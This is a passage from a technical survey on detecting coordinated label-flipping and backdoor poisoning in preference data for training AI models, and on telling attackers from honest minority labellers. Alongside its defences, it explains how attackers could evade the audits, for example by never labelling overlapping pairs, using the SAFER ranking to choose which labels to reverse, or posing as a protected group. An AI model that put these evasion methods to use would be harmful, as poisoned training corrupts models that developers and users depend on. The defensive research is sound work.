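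Trusted labels do not help when the labels being audited are correct. Duan and colleagues note that labelling platforms use known-answer questions and trust scores, and that the altered images in their attack are designed to pass such checks. When three people compared 120 of the altered images with the worse alternatives, the result matched the intended label in 91.7% of pairs. Asked to look for anything abnormal, they flagged 0.8% of the altered images, although individual reviewers flagged up to 7.5%. A record of who labelled each pair would lead an investigator to innocent annotators, so the developer would need to know who supplied the images.

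### Errors that labellers share

Comparing labellers can reveal coordination that no individual record shows. If two labellers each get 10% of items wrong, independently, they should share about one wrong answer on 100 items that both have labelled (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). The chance of their sharing eight or more is about 1 in 120,000.

That is strong evidence if the developer already suspects these two people, but weaker if they were found by searching the whole workforce for the most suspicious pair. A thousand labellers form almost 500,000 pairs, and if every pair had 100 items in common, about four innocent pairs would share eight or more errors.

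Labellers may also make the same mistakes because some items are hard. If ten of the 100 items mislead 80% of people and the rest are easy, two honest labellers can each have a 10% error rate and share six or seven errors on average. They will share eight or more about a quarter of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models that allow for this by including an error tendency for each item as well as each labeller. But if attackers reverse most of the labels on a topic, such a model may treat the topic as hard. A developer can test this by giving the items to trusted reviewers. If the reviewers find them easy and the labellers keep making the same mistakes, difficulty is unlikely to explain the mistakes.

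A developer needs to know the right answers to count shared errors. Without them, the developer sees only how often labellers agree, and colluders can look like excellent labellers. The table compares three pairs of labellers on 100 items. The outside labeller in the last row makes independent errors 10% of the time.

| | Two independent labellers, 10% errors each | Two colluders, 10% errors each, eight shared | Two careful labellers, 2% errors each |
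|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | about 1 | 8 | about 0 |
| Agreement with each other | 82% | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement with an outside labeller | 82% | 82% | 88% |

The colluders agree with each other exactly as often as the careful pair do, and only comparison with an outside labeller separates the two pairs. A six-point difference is hard to detect on 100 items and would take several hundred shared items to establish. In related theoretical work, Ibrahim and colleagues report that under the Dawid–Skene model and mild conditions, three labellers with enough shared items are sufficient to work out each one's error pattern, provided their errors are independent.

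Other methods don't assume that labellers are independent. They sort labellers into groups whose answers correlate, estimate one collective answer for each group, and then combine the groups' answers. Five people following one plan would count roughly as one person. Ibrahim and colleagues present a simulation with 80 labellers in four groups, in which methods that estimated the groups first were more accurate than the same methods without grouping. However, a group whose answers correlate may also be honest.

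Colluders can defeat all these comparisons by never labelling the same pair. This is easy in many preference datasets because each pair gets only one label. A developer can prevent it by sending some pairs to a second and third labeller chosen at random, but the extra labels cost money. If 5% of pairs get a second label, only two or three of an attacker's 50 flips will be among them.

### Influence on the model

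Influence functions are a statistical tool for estimating how a trained model would change without a particular training example. They connect a label to its effect, which is what separates a targeted flip from a random one. For a preference pair i, the estimated change in the loss on a set of test pairs after removing pair i is

change in test loss ≈ g_test · H⁻¹ g_i

where g_i is the gradient of the pair's loss, g_test is the gradient of the test loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative result means that the model would do better on the test pairs without this label.

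Random flips affect many behaviours, so few of them will do much harm on any one test set. Coordinated flips should all appear near the top of the list of harmful labels for the behaviour they target. A developer could then check whether the most harmful labels come from a small number of sources.

The test pairs need trusted labels and must cover the behaviour under attack. If the test pairs never contain the trigger, removing the poisoned pairs from the training data may hardly change the test loss, so the poisoned pairs will look harmless.

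Coordinated labels also mask each other's influence. In the simple chest-pain model, the attacker supplies 50 of the 60 labels, and the model gives the attacker's answer a probability of 83%. Removing one false label lowers this by about 0.3 percentage points, so adding up the 50 individual effects gives about 14 points. Removing all 50 together lowers the probability from 83% to zero, because the 10 remaining labels are honest. A developer who measures influence one label at a time would badly underestimate the attack. Removing whole groups of labels is more accurate, but the developer must first decide which labels belong together.

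### Content and internal features

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model's internal activity to look for suspicious labels. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal to help with a harmful request.

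From the 16,384 features of its autoencoder, SAFER selects those whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected responses, then uses GPT-4o to rate how relevant each one is to safety. The main experiments use 32 features with the highest rating. For each response, SAFER adds up the activity of the safe features, subtracts that of the unsafe ones and divides by the response's length. A pair's score is the preferred response's result minus the rejected one's, so a strongly negative score suggests that the preferred response is the less safe one.

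In tests with about 102,000 pairs, removing a small number of the lowest-scoring pairs improved the reward model's results on a safety benchmark. Reversing the labels of the highest-scoring pairs made its safety results sharply worse, with little effect on ordinary chat. An attacker can therefore use the same ranking to choose which labels to reverse. The experiments show that the score can be used to find pairs that matter for safety, but not that it can be used to find labels someone has reversed.

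A low score alone does not distinguish random errors from deliberate ones, since either kind of flip on a clear safety question would score equally low. The developer would again have to check whether low-scoring pairs share a topic or a source. An attacker who wants a model to promote a brand could avoid detection because the 32 features all concern safety.

SAFER also uses the labels under audit to classify features as safe or unsafe. Suppose one feature is active only in responses that recommend emergency care for chest pain. With 50 of the 60 labels reversed, that feature appears mostly in rejected responses, so SAFER would classify it as unsafe and give the ten honest pairs the lowest scores. A broader feature, such as "recommends professional help", would be harder to corrupt, because honest labels on many other topics would still identify it as safe.

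Simpler content checks look for responses that are unusual for the dataset. The best of the six detectors Duan and colleagues tested was of this type. It measured how far the encoder's representation of the preferred image lay from those of clean images, allowing for their normal spread. Its AUROC was 0.81, and it caught 23.8% of the poisoned pairs at a 5% false-alarm rate and 6.4% at a 1% rate.

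Part of this success may come from the detector recognizing an image generator's style, since the poisoned images came from one generator and the clean ones from 18 others. Another detector applied to the same representations did worse than chance. At the 5% threshold, about 9% of the best detector's flags would be correct if 2% of the pairs were poisoned. That could justify checking where the flagged images came from, but not deleting them automatically.

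### Scoring each source with a model trained without it

Many of these audits are weakened because the suspect labels help train the model used to judge them. A developer could avoid this by scoring each source's labels with a model trained only on the other sources' labels. This is a proposal, not an established method for preference data.

If the source makes random errors, its labels should conflict with the model's predictions at a similar rate on every topic, though more often on close comparisons. If the source is attacking one topic, the conflicts should be concentrated there and include pairs with high-confidence predictions.

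Leaving out one source at a time is not enough when several collude. Suppose attackers A and B each supplied 25 of the false chest-pain labels and honest labellers supplied ten correct ones. If the audit leaves out only A, the model trains on B's 25 false labels and the ten correct ones, so it gives the attackers' answer a probability of about 71%, and A's labels look mostly right. If the audit leaves out both attackers, the model trains only on the ten correct labels, and its predictions contradict all fifty false ones.

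Testing every combination of sources quickly becomes impractical, because 100 sources form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A developer would first need a reason to group particular sources, such as shared errors, similar registration details or matching submission times. An attacker who controls most of the labels on a topic through accounts with no visible connection could still pass the audit.

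The closest published test uses images of digits. Dawson and Polikar train a separate model for each labeller, using that person's labels and everyone else's images with the labels removed. Each model then predicts how its labeller would have labelled all the other images. The method combines these predictions with the real labels, so each labeller contributes one label per image, however many they originally supplied.

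In one experiment by Dawson and Polikar, nine honest labellers gave 1,000 labels each while a single adversary gave up to 49,000. Three leading noise-tolerant methods that ignored labeller identities failed as the adversary's share grew, but Dawson and Polikar's method remained accurate. When they increased the number of adversaries instead, their method held up better than the others but eventually failed too. One person with many accounts would be closer to this second case.

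Their adversaries also gave wrong answers on every kind of image, which makes them easier to model than someone who lies about one topic. If a labeller lies only about chest pain, and only six of their 100 preference pairs concern it, a model of that labeller may not learn the pattern. The method could still help an audit because it predicts every labeller's answer to every item, so a developer could look for shared errors between people who never labelled the same pair. However, models of the same design may also make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to the labellers.

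### Testing the finished model

A developer can also test the trained model for signs of an attack, for example by inserting words from the training prompts into test prompts and checking whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Random labelling errors do not depend on the wording of a prompt, so they are unlikely to make one phrase cause a large, consistent change.

The search is practical for single words, since trying 50,000 words in 20 test prompts each would require a million responses. But the same vocabulary contains more than a billion pairs of words, and a trigger may also be a topic or a tone, like the angry requests used by Dutta and colleagues. It makes sense to start with phrases that are common in one source's prompts and rare elsewhere. The search won't detect an attack that has no trigger.

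The developer also has to measure the behaviour that the attack changed. In experiments by Duan and colleagues, poisoning changed two measures of image quality by at most 0.6% on ordinary prompts, so routine quality tests would have missed it. They also tried two safety filters on the finished generators. For prompts about traffic accidents, where the attack added blood, one filter reduced the share of images that contained blood and got through from 62% to 4%, but it blocked three-quarters of all the images. For the other five attacks, neither filter lowered the equivalent share by more than three percentage points. One of those attacks added strawberries to fruit, and safety filters are not designed to block harmless content like that.

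Once a source is under suspicion, the most direct test is to train the model with and without its labels. The comparison needs a control in which the developer removes the same number of randomly chosen labels from other sources, since losing any data can change a model. It also needs several runs. In one of Zhao and Wressnegger's tests of Harvey, the attack succeeded 40% of the time on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 51 percentage points. The attack almost always worked in some runs and almost never worked in others. A developer who trained only one model could have concluded either that the data were clean or that the defence was useless.

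Even a clear difference between models trained with and without a source's data does not prove that the source planted the attack. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data to the poisoned examples. Leaving out the clean data would have removed the backdoor, so a developer relying on this test would have blamed an innocent source. The developer should also check whether the suspect labels contain the trigger or favour the unwanted behaviour.

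### An order of work

The cheap audits can narrow the search for the expensive ones, but only if the developer has kept the necessary records. A workable sequence would be:

1. **Save the original data before training.** This means every prompt, response and label, along with who supplied the responses, who chose between them and when. Dawson and Polikar urge dataset builders to keep labeller identities. Some noise-tolerant methods drop or reverse labels, so a developer who stores only the processed dataset may lose the evidence.
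2. **Build in some overlap.** Send a random share of pairs to two or three labellers, and do not let them choose which ones. Add extra checks on topics where a wrong answer could cause serious harm.
3. **Record margins and weights throughout training.** Save them at regular intervals, not just at the end. A short run of ordinary DPO on the same data provides a useful comparison, because it shows which labels the noise-tolerant method has discounted or amplified.
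4. **Look for clusters.** Count low-weight labels and labels that the model learned unusually early, then break both counts down by topic, source and recurring phrase. A cluster of either kind deserves attention.
5. **Ask trusted reviewers to relabel the clusters.** Hide the original labels and sources from them, and mix in unflagged pairs on the same topics. Include labels that have kept a high weight, since these may be the attacker's.
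6. **Compare the sources.** Look for shared errors on items that reviewers find easy. Group the sources that seem connected, train a model without the whole group, and score the group's labels with it.
7. **Retrain with and without the suspect group.** Use several runs and a control that removes random labels. Test the behaviour that the suspect labels favour, with and without any phrase that is unusually common in their prompts.
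8. **Only then change the training set.** Keep the originals and record the reason for each label that is dropped, reversed or given less weight, so that someone can reverse the decision if the labels turn out to be honest.

The first four steps mostly require storage, some duplicate labelling and a short training run. The last two training comparisons require much more compute for a large model, so a developer might run them on a smaller one first. But a smaller model may not learn the same backdoor, so a negative result on it would not rule out an adversarial source.

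## Can an audit tell an attack from an honest minority?

The audits in the previous section look for labellers who depart from the majority in the same way. People who share a culture, a profession or a political view also depart from it in the same way. Correlated labels show that the labellers have something in common, which could be a similar upbringing or a coordinated plan. As before, calculations without a named source are illustrations or derivations, not published results.

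### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose nine people compare answers to questions, including some about caring for an elderly parent. On those, six favour a care home and three favour care at home. The three may come from a community where families look after their own parents, or a company that sells home-care services may be paying them.

| Comparison | Labellers 1–6 | Labellers 7–9, if they share a custom | Labellers 7–9, if the company pays them |
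|---|---|---|---|
| Father with dementia: care home or care at home | Care home | Care at home | Care at home |
| Mother recovering from a fall: care home or care at home | Care home | Care at home | Care at home |
| Two explanations of a pension, one with a wrong date | Correct one | Correct one | Correct one |
| Two soup recipes, one missing a step | Complete one | Complete one | Complete one |

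The last two columns are identical. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an attack given the labels = odds beforehand × P(labels if attack) / P(labels if custom)

When an attack and an honest minority predict the same labels, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the labels don't change the odds between the two explanations. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more labels of the same kind would not solve it.

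Trusted reviewers, who helped with factual errors, are less useful here. If they share the majority's view of care homes, they will find these pairs easy and mark the three dissenters wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an objective right answer does not always exist, for example in medical diagnosis and artistic evaluation. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes ("noise") from disagreement caused by personal beliefs ("signal"). That distinction helps a developer decide which tasks should have a single answer, but it doesn't cover an attacker, whose labels are deliberate but not sincere.

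### Evidence from outside the labels

An audit can start with account records. Three accounts that registered in the same hour and work in bursts at the same times look more like a coordinated attack than an honest minority. But a recruitment agency might also sign up members of one community on the same afternoon.

A developer can also ask labellers to explain their choices. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes earlier work by Weber-Genzel and colleagues that collects annotators' explanations and uses them to separate errors from valid disagreement. Sincere labellers should be able to explain a choice in their own words, but a labeller paid to make that choice can have a language model write an equally plausible explanation.

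Feedback on related prompts is harder to fake, provided the developer picks prompts for which the two explanations predict different preferences. In the example, a useful pair would compare care by relatives with care by a paid service, since annotators who follow the custom would favour the relatives and the company would favour the service. A belief in family duty should also affect feedback on questions about childcare or lending money to a brother.

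An audit can also reword the responses to test whether a preference depends on a particular phrase. If the three labellers prefer home care only when the response contains that phrase, removing it will remove the preference. Honest opinions also shift with wording, so the audit should compare how much the three change their answers with how much the other six do.

When a response makes a factual claim, such as that people with dementia never fall at home, a reviewer can check it, and the labeller's motive no longer matters much. Similarly, the developer should correct advice to stay at home with chest pain, whether the advice came from a saboteur or from someone who sincerely trusts herbal tea as a treatment.

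An attacker who knows about these tests can imitate the minority on all of them, but only by giving the labels that the minority would have given. The company could still inflate the number of people who seem to hold the view, but it could no longer use its labels to promote its own product.

### Filters that remove dissenters

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how often ordinary quality filters make this mistake. It tests three ways of ranking annotators by their labels alone. One measures average agreement with other annotators. CrowdTruth also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items. MACE estimates the probability that each annotator is answering properly instead of spamming.

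They needed datasets that still contained responses from known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset's creators classed 19 of the people as spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 counted as spammers.

A filter that removes nobody classifies about 85% of the annotators correctly in the first dataset and 81% in the second, because most annotators are honest. On the safety data, MACE and the agreement score beat that baseline only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2–4%. On the crowdworker survey, no method beat removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

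Fleisig and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the mistaken assumption that spammers answer randomly. Most spammers' labels varied about as much as everyone else's, and the few spammers who stood out gave unusually fixed answers. In simulations, all three methods did well against random clicking, but the two agreement-based ones failed against people who always chose the most common answer. On subjective questions, such people get fairly high agreement scores, while sincere dissenters get low ones.

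These spammers were not coordinating, and the creators could have been wrong about who was a spammer. The results are stronger evidence about the danger to honest people than about the chance of catching an attacker. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding information on timing, annotators' past acceptance rates, and test questions with verifiable answers.

### The case for one collective preference

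Noise-tolerant training also has to include an assumption about how to treat dissent, usually without anyone looking at the people involved. In the first version of their RE-PO paper, Cao and colleagues treat structured disagreement as equivalent to noise when the aim is to learn one collective preference. The method assumes that every pair has a single noise-free label.

There is a reasonable case for training toward a single target. A model with no information about its user still has to produce an answer, and no answer can satisfy two groups who want opposite things. A single target also needs less data than a separate one for each group, and it leaves an attacker no separate group to take over.

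Cao and colleagues' examples make the assumption look safer than it is. In one, the prompt asks for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response labelled as better gives the right number and then rambles through unrelated problems. RE-PO puts the probability that this label is correct at about 4%, and almost any reader would agree, because the prompt itself states what the response should contain.

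Cao and colleagues' results on labellers are harder to interpret. On MultiPref, the dataset with identified labellers, a low-reliability minority appeared at all four starting values they tried, from 0.80 to 0.99. They describe these people as noisy annotators, but people with a consistent minority view would look the same.

The earlier reliability calculations imply that RE-PO would penalize an honest person who disagrees with the model on many topics far more heavily than an attacker who lies about only one. Dr. DPO does not track individual people, but at its default setting it can erase even a large minority's view on a topic.

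Jian and Yang also place noisy feedback and plural values in one category, which they call preference-level shift. TPO responds to both by weakening the majority's preference. This suppresses the minority less, but it also lets an attacker's labels keep influencing the model.

### Modelling the disagreement instead

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows the harm that learning a single preference can do, using the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to university. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on everyone's votes teaches the model to leave the grants out. If the information is worth minus one unit to each of the 80% who are well off and ten units to each of the others, including it produces an average gain of 1.2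 units, even though four in five votes go against it.

"Distributional Preference Learning" uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. Its method gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one, and measures how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the figure was 0.89 for labels about helpfulness, 0.77 for labels about harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected that the combined labels followed two different instructions without being given that information.

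A developer could use this to find contested topics, but not to learn why they are contested, because hidden context includes diverse values, mixed instructions and irrational mistakes. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) adds that such a model averages over the hidden context separately for each response. The model therefore does not capture how one person's outlook carries over from one label to the next, and an audit needs that information to group labellers.

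Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose scoring each response at the 1st percentile of its range. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, the reward model then preferred the harmful response 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% under ordinary training. But this method lets the people who dislike a response most decide its score. If the model recovered the spread of opinion exactly, attackers with slightly more than 1% of the labels could set the score of any response they chose to rate poorly.

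NUTMEG, a method from Ivey and colleagues, infers a separate right answer for each declared group, along with the probability that each labeller is answering properly. In simulations with random spam, its estimates of labellers' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one right answer for everybody. With five labels per item, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the answers of a group that made up 30% of labellers. For a group of 10%, it would have needed more than fifteen labels per item to do as well, but many preference datasets have only one label per item.

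### When the protected group is the attacker

None of this work tests a group acting in bad faith. NUTMEG assumes that members of a group who answer properly all give the same label, so attackers who declare themselves a group and agree with each other look like competent members of it. They could also join an existing group. If 50 honest people in a workforce of 1,000 belong to it, 51 impostors are enough to outnumber them.

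Group-robust training can give such a group more influence. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace DPO's average loss with the loss of whichever group the model currently fits worst:

minimise over models: the largest DPO loss of any group

During training, a group's weight grows with its accumulated loss, and the method corrects for group size so that large groups don't dominate. Suppose 95% of the labels on a topic come from people who all choose one answer, and the other 5% come from a group that always chooses the opposite. If the model can't distinguish the groups, DPO converges to a 5% probability for the small group's answer. The group-robust version converges to 50%, the only point where the two groups' losses are equal. Each label from the small group then has 19 times the weight of a label from the large one, whether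 the small group is an honest minority or an attacker.

Ramesh and colleagues' method can limit the danger because it adds the group's name or description to the prompt, which lets a model with enough capacity learn a separate answer for each group. If it does, the attacker's answer reaches only users whom the developer assigns to the attacker's group. That would contain an attack through an invented group, but it would not protect members of a real group that impostors had taken over.

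The other limit is a cap on how far the groups' weights can move from their shares of the data. Jian and Yang include one in the full version of TPO, which also raises the weight of badly served groups. With a cap of ten percentage points, the 5% group's weight could rise to 15%, and the probability of its answer would also settle at 15%, leaving out TPO's other penalties. A developer could choose the cap by asking how much influence a group should have if it turned out to be fraudulent.

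### Labellers who exaggerate

Some labellers overstate a sincere view to gain influence, so they are neither attackers nor entirely honest. Someone who really prefers formal answers 70% of the time might choose them 95% of the time, which makes the preference look about 3.5 times as strong on the Bradley–Terry model's scale. Their labels are then the same as those of someone who sincerely holds the stronger preference.

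Siththaranjan and colleagues explain why this can work. When training ignores who gave each label, it ranks responses by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, which amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under that rule, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival lower than they honestly would.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the problem for rewards that are linear in a response's features. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can expect a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do. In a version of one of their examples, one labeller cares only about politeness and a second only about detail. Response A scores ½ on both qualities, and response B scores ¾ on politeness and 0 on detail. With honest reports, A wins with a total value of 1 against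 ¾. If the first labeller pretends to dislike detail as much as they like politeness, the two reports about detail cancel and B wins, so the first labeller gains ¼ and the second loses ½.

The damage can be far worse with more labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, make an existing method that maximises estimated average welfare perform almost arbitrarily badly. They also show that labellers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect whoever is worst off.

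Full protection can greatly reduce welfare. In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labellers. The proof models training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller's preferences or choose between two fixed options, and both can produce very poor results for everyone else.

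Their compromise fits a separate reward model to each labeller and takes the median weight for each feature. If five people give politeness weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last person claims 1,000, whereas the average would jump from 4 to 202. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. It requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently. If each person's labels also cover the possible policies well, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per person.

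The bound on lost welfare has two main parts, one proportional to 1/√k and the other to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of labels from each. Adding labellers shrinks the first part and enlarges the second. With 100 labellers instead of 10, each person would have to provide a hundred times as many labels to keep the second part unchanged. The second part remains even when all the labellers want the same thing.

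Strategyproofness also addresses a narrower problem than poisoning. It guarantees that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences alone, but a group that coordinates its reports may still gain. It encourages attackers to state their real preferences, but those preferences still affect the result. And a median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, which the low-income students needed the model to account for.

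### What each mistake costs

A developer who cannot be certain has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that a suspicious group is an attack, given all the evidence. Let M be the harm of leaving an attacker in the data and F the harm of removing an honest group. Removal does less expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an attack would be nine times as harmful as silencing an honest minority, removing the suspect feedback makes sense whenever the probability of an attack is above 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if the harms are equal, and to 90% if silencing the minority would be nine times as harmful.

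An audit's flag is rarely enough to reach the higher thresholds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clusters of similar labellers are attacks, and an audit flags 80% of the attacks and 5% of the honest clusters. It will flag 16 attacks and 49 honest clusters, so p, the probability that a flagged cluster is an attack, is about 25%. If the accounts in a flagged cluster also share a registration pattern that is ten times as common among attacks as among honest clusters, p rises to about 77%. That would justify removing the cluster if keeping an attack and silencing honest people were equally harmful, but not where silencing people is the greater danger.

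The harms depend on the topic. Wrong advice about chest pain can kill, so M is large, and medical evidence can settle which answer is right, so correcting a sincere group does little harm. No such evidence can settle the care-home question. A successful attack on that question would sell some home-care contracts, while removing the dissenters would teach the model that one community's way of life is wrong. Contested political questions are the hardest, because both harms may be large and facts can't settle which answer is right.

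There are also responses other than removal. Asking for reasons or collecting a second set of labels silences nobody, so either can be worthwhile when p is only a few percent. Capping the group's total weight should require more evidence than these, but less than removal. Reversing the labels should require the most, because an honest group would then be training the model against its own views.

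A filter can have a low overall false-alarm rate and still remove much of a small group. If a community makes up 2% of labellers and a filter wrongly removes half of it and nobody else, it has removed only 1% of the workforce. A developer should therefore count false alarms separately for each known group. The counts should be rechecked after every round of filtering, because each removal makes the remaining labellers agree more closely, which makes anyone who still dissents look more suspicious.
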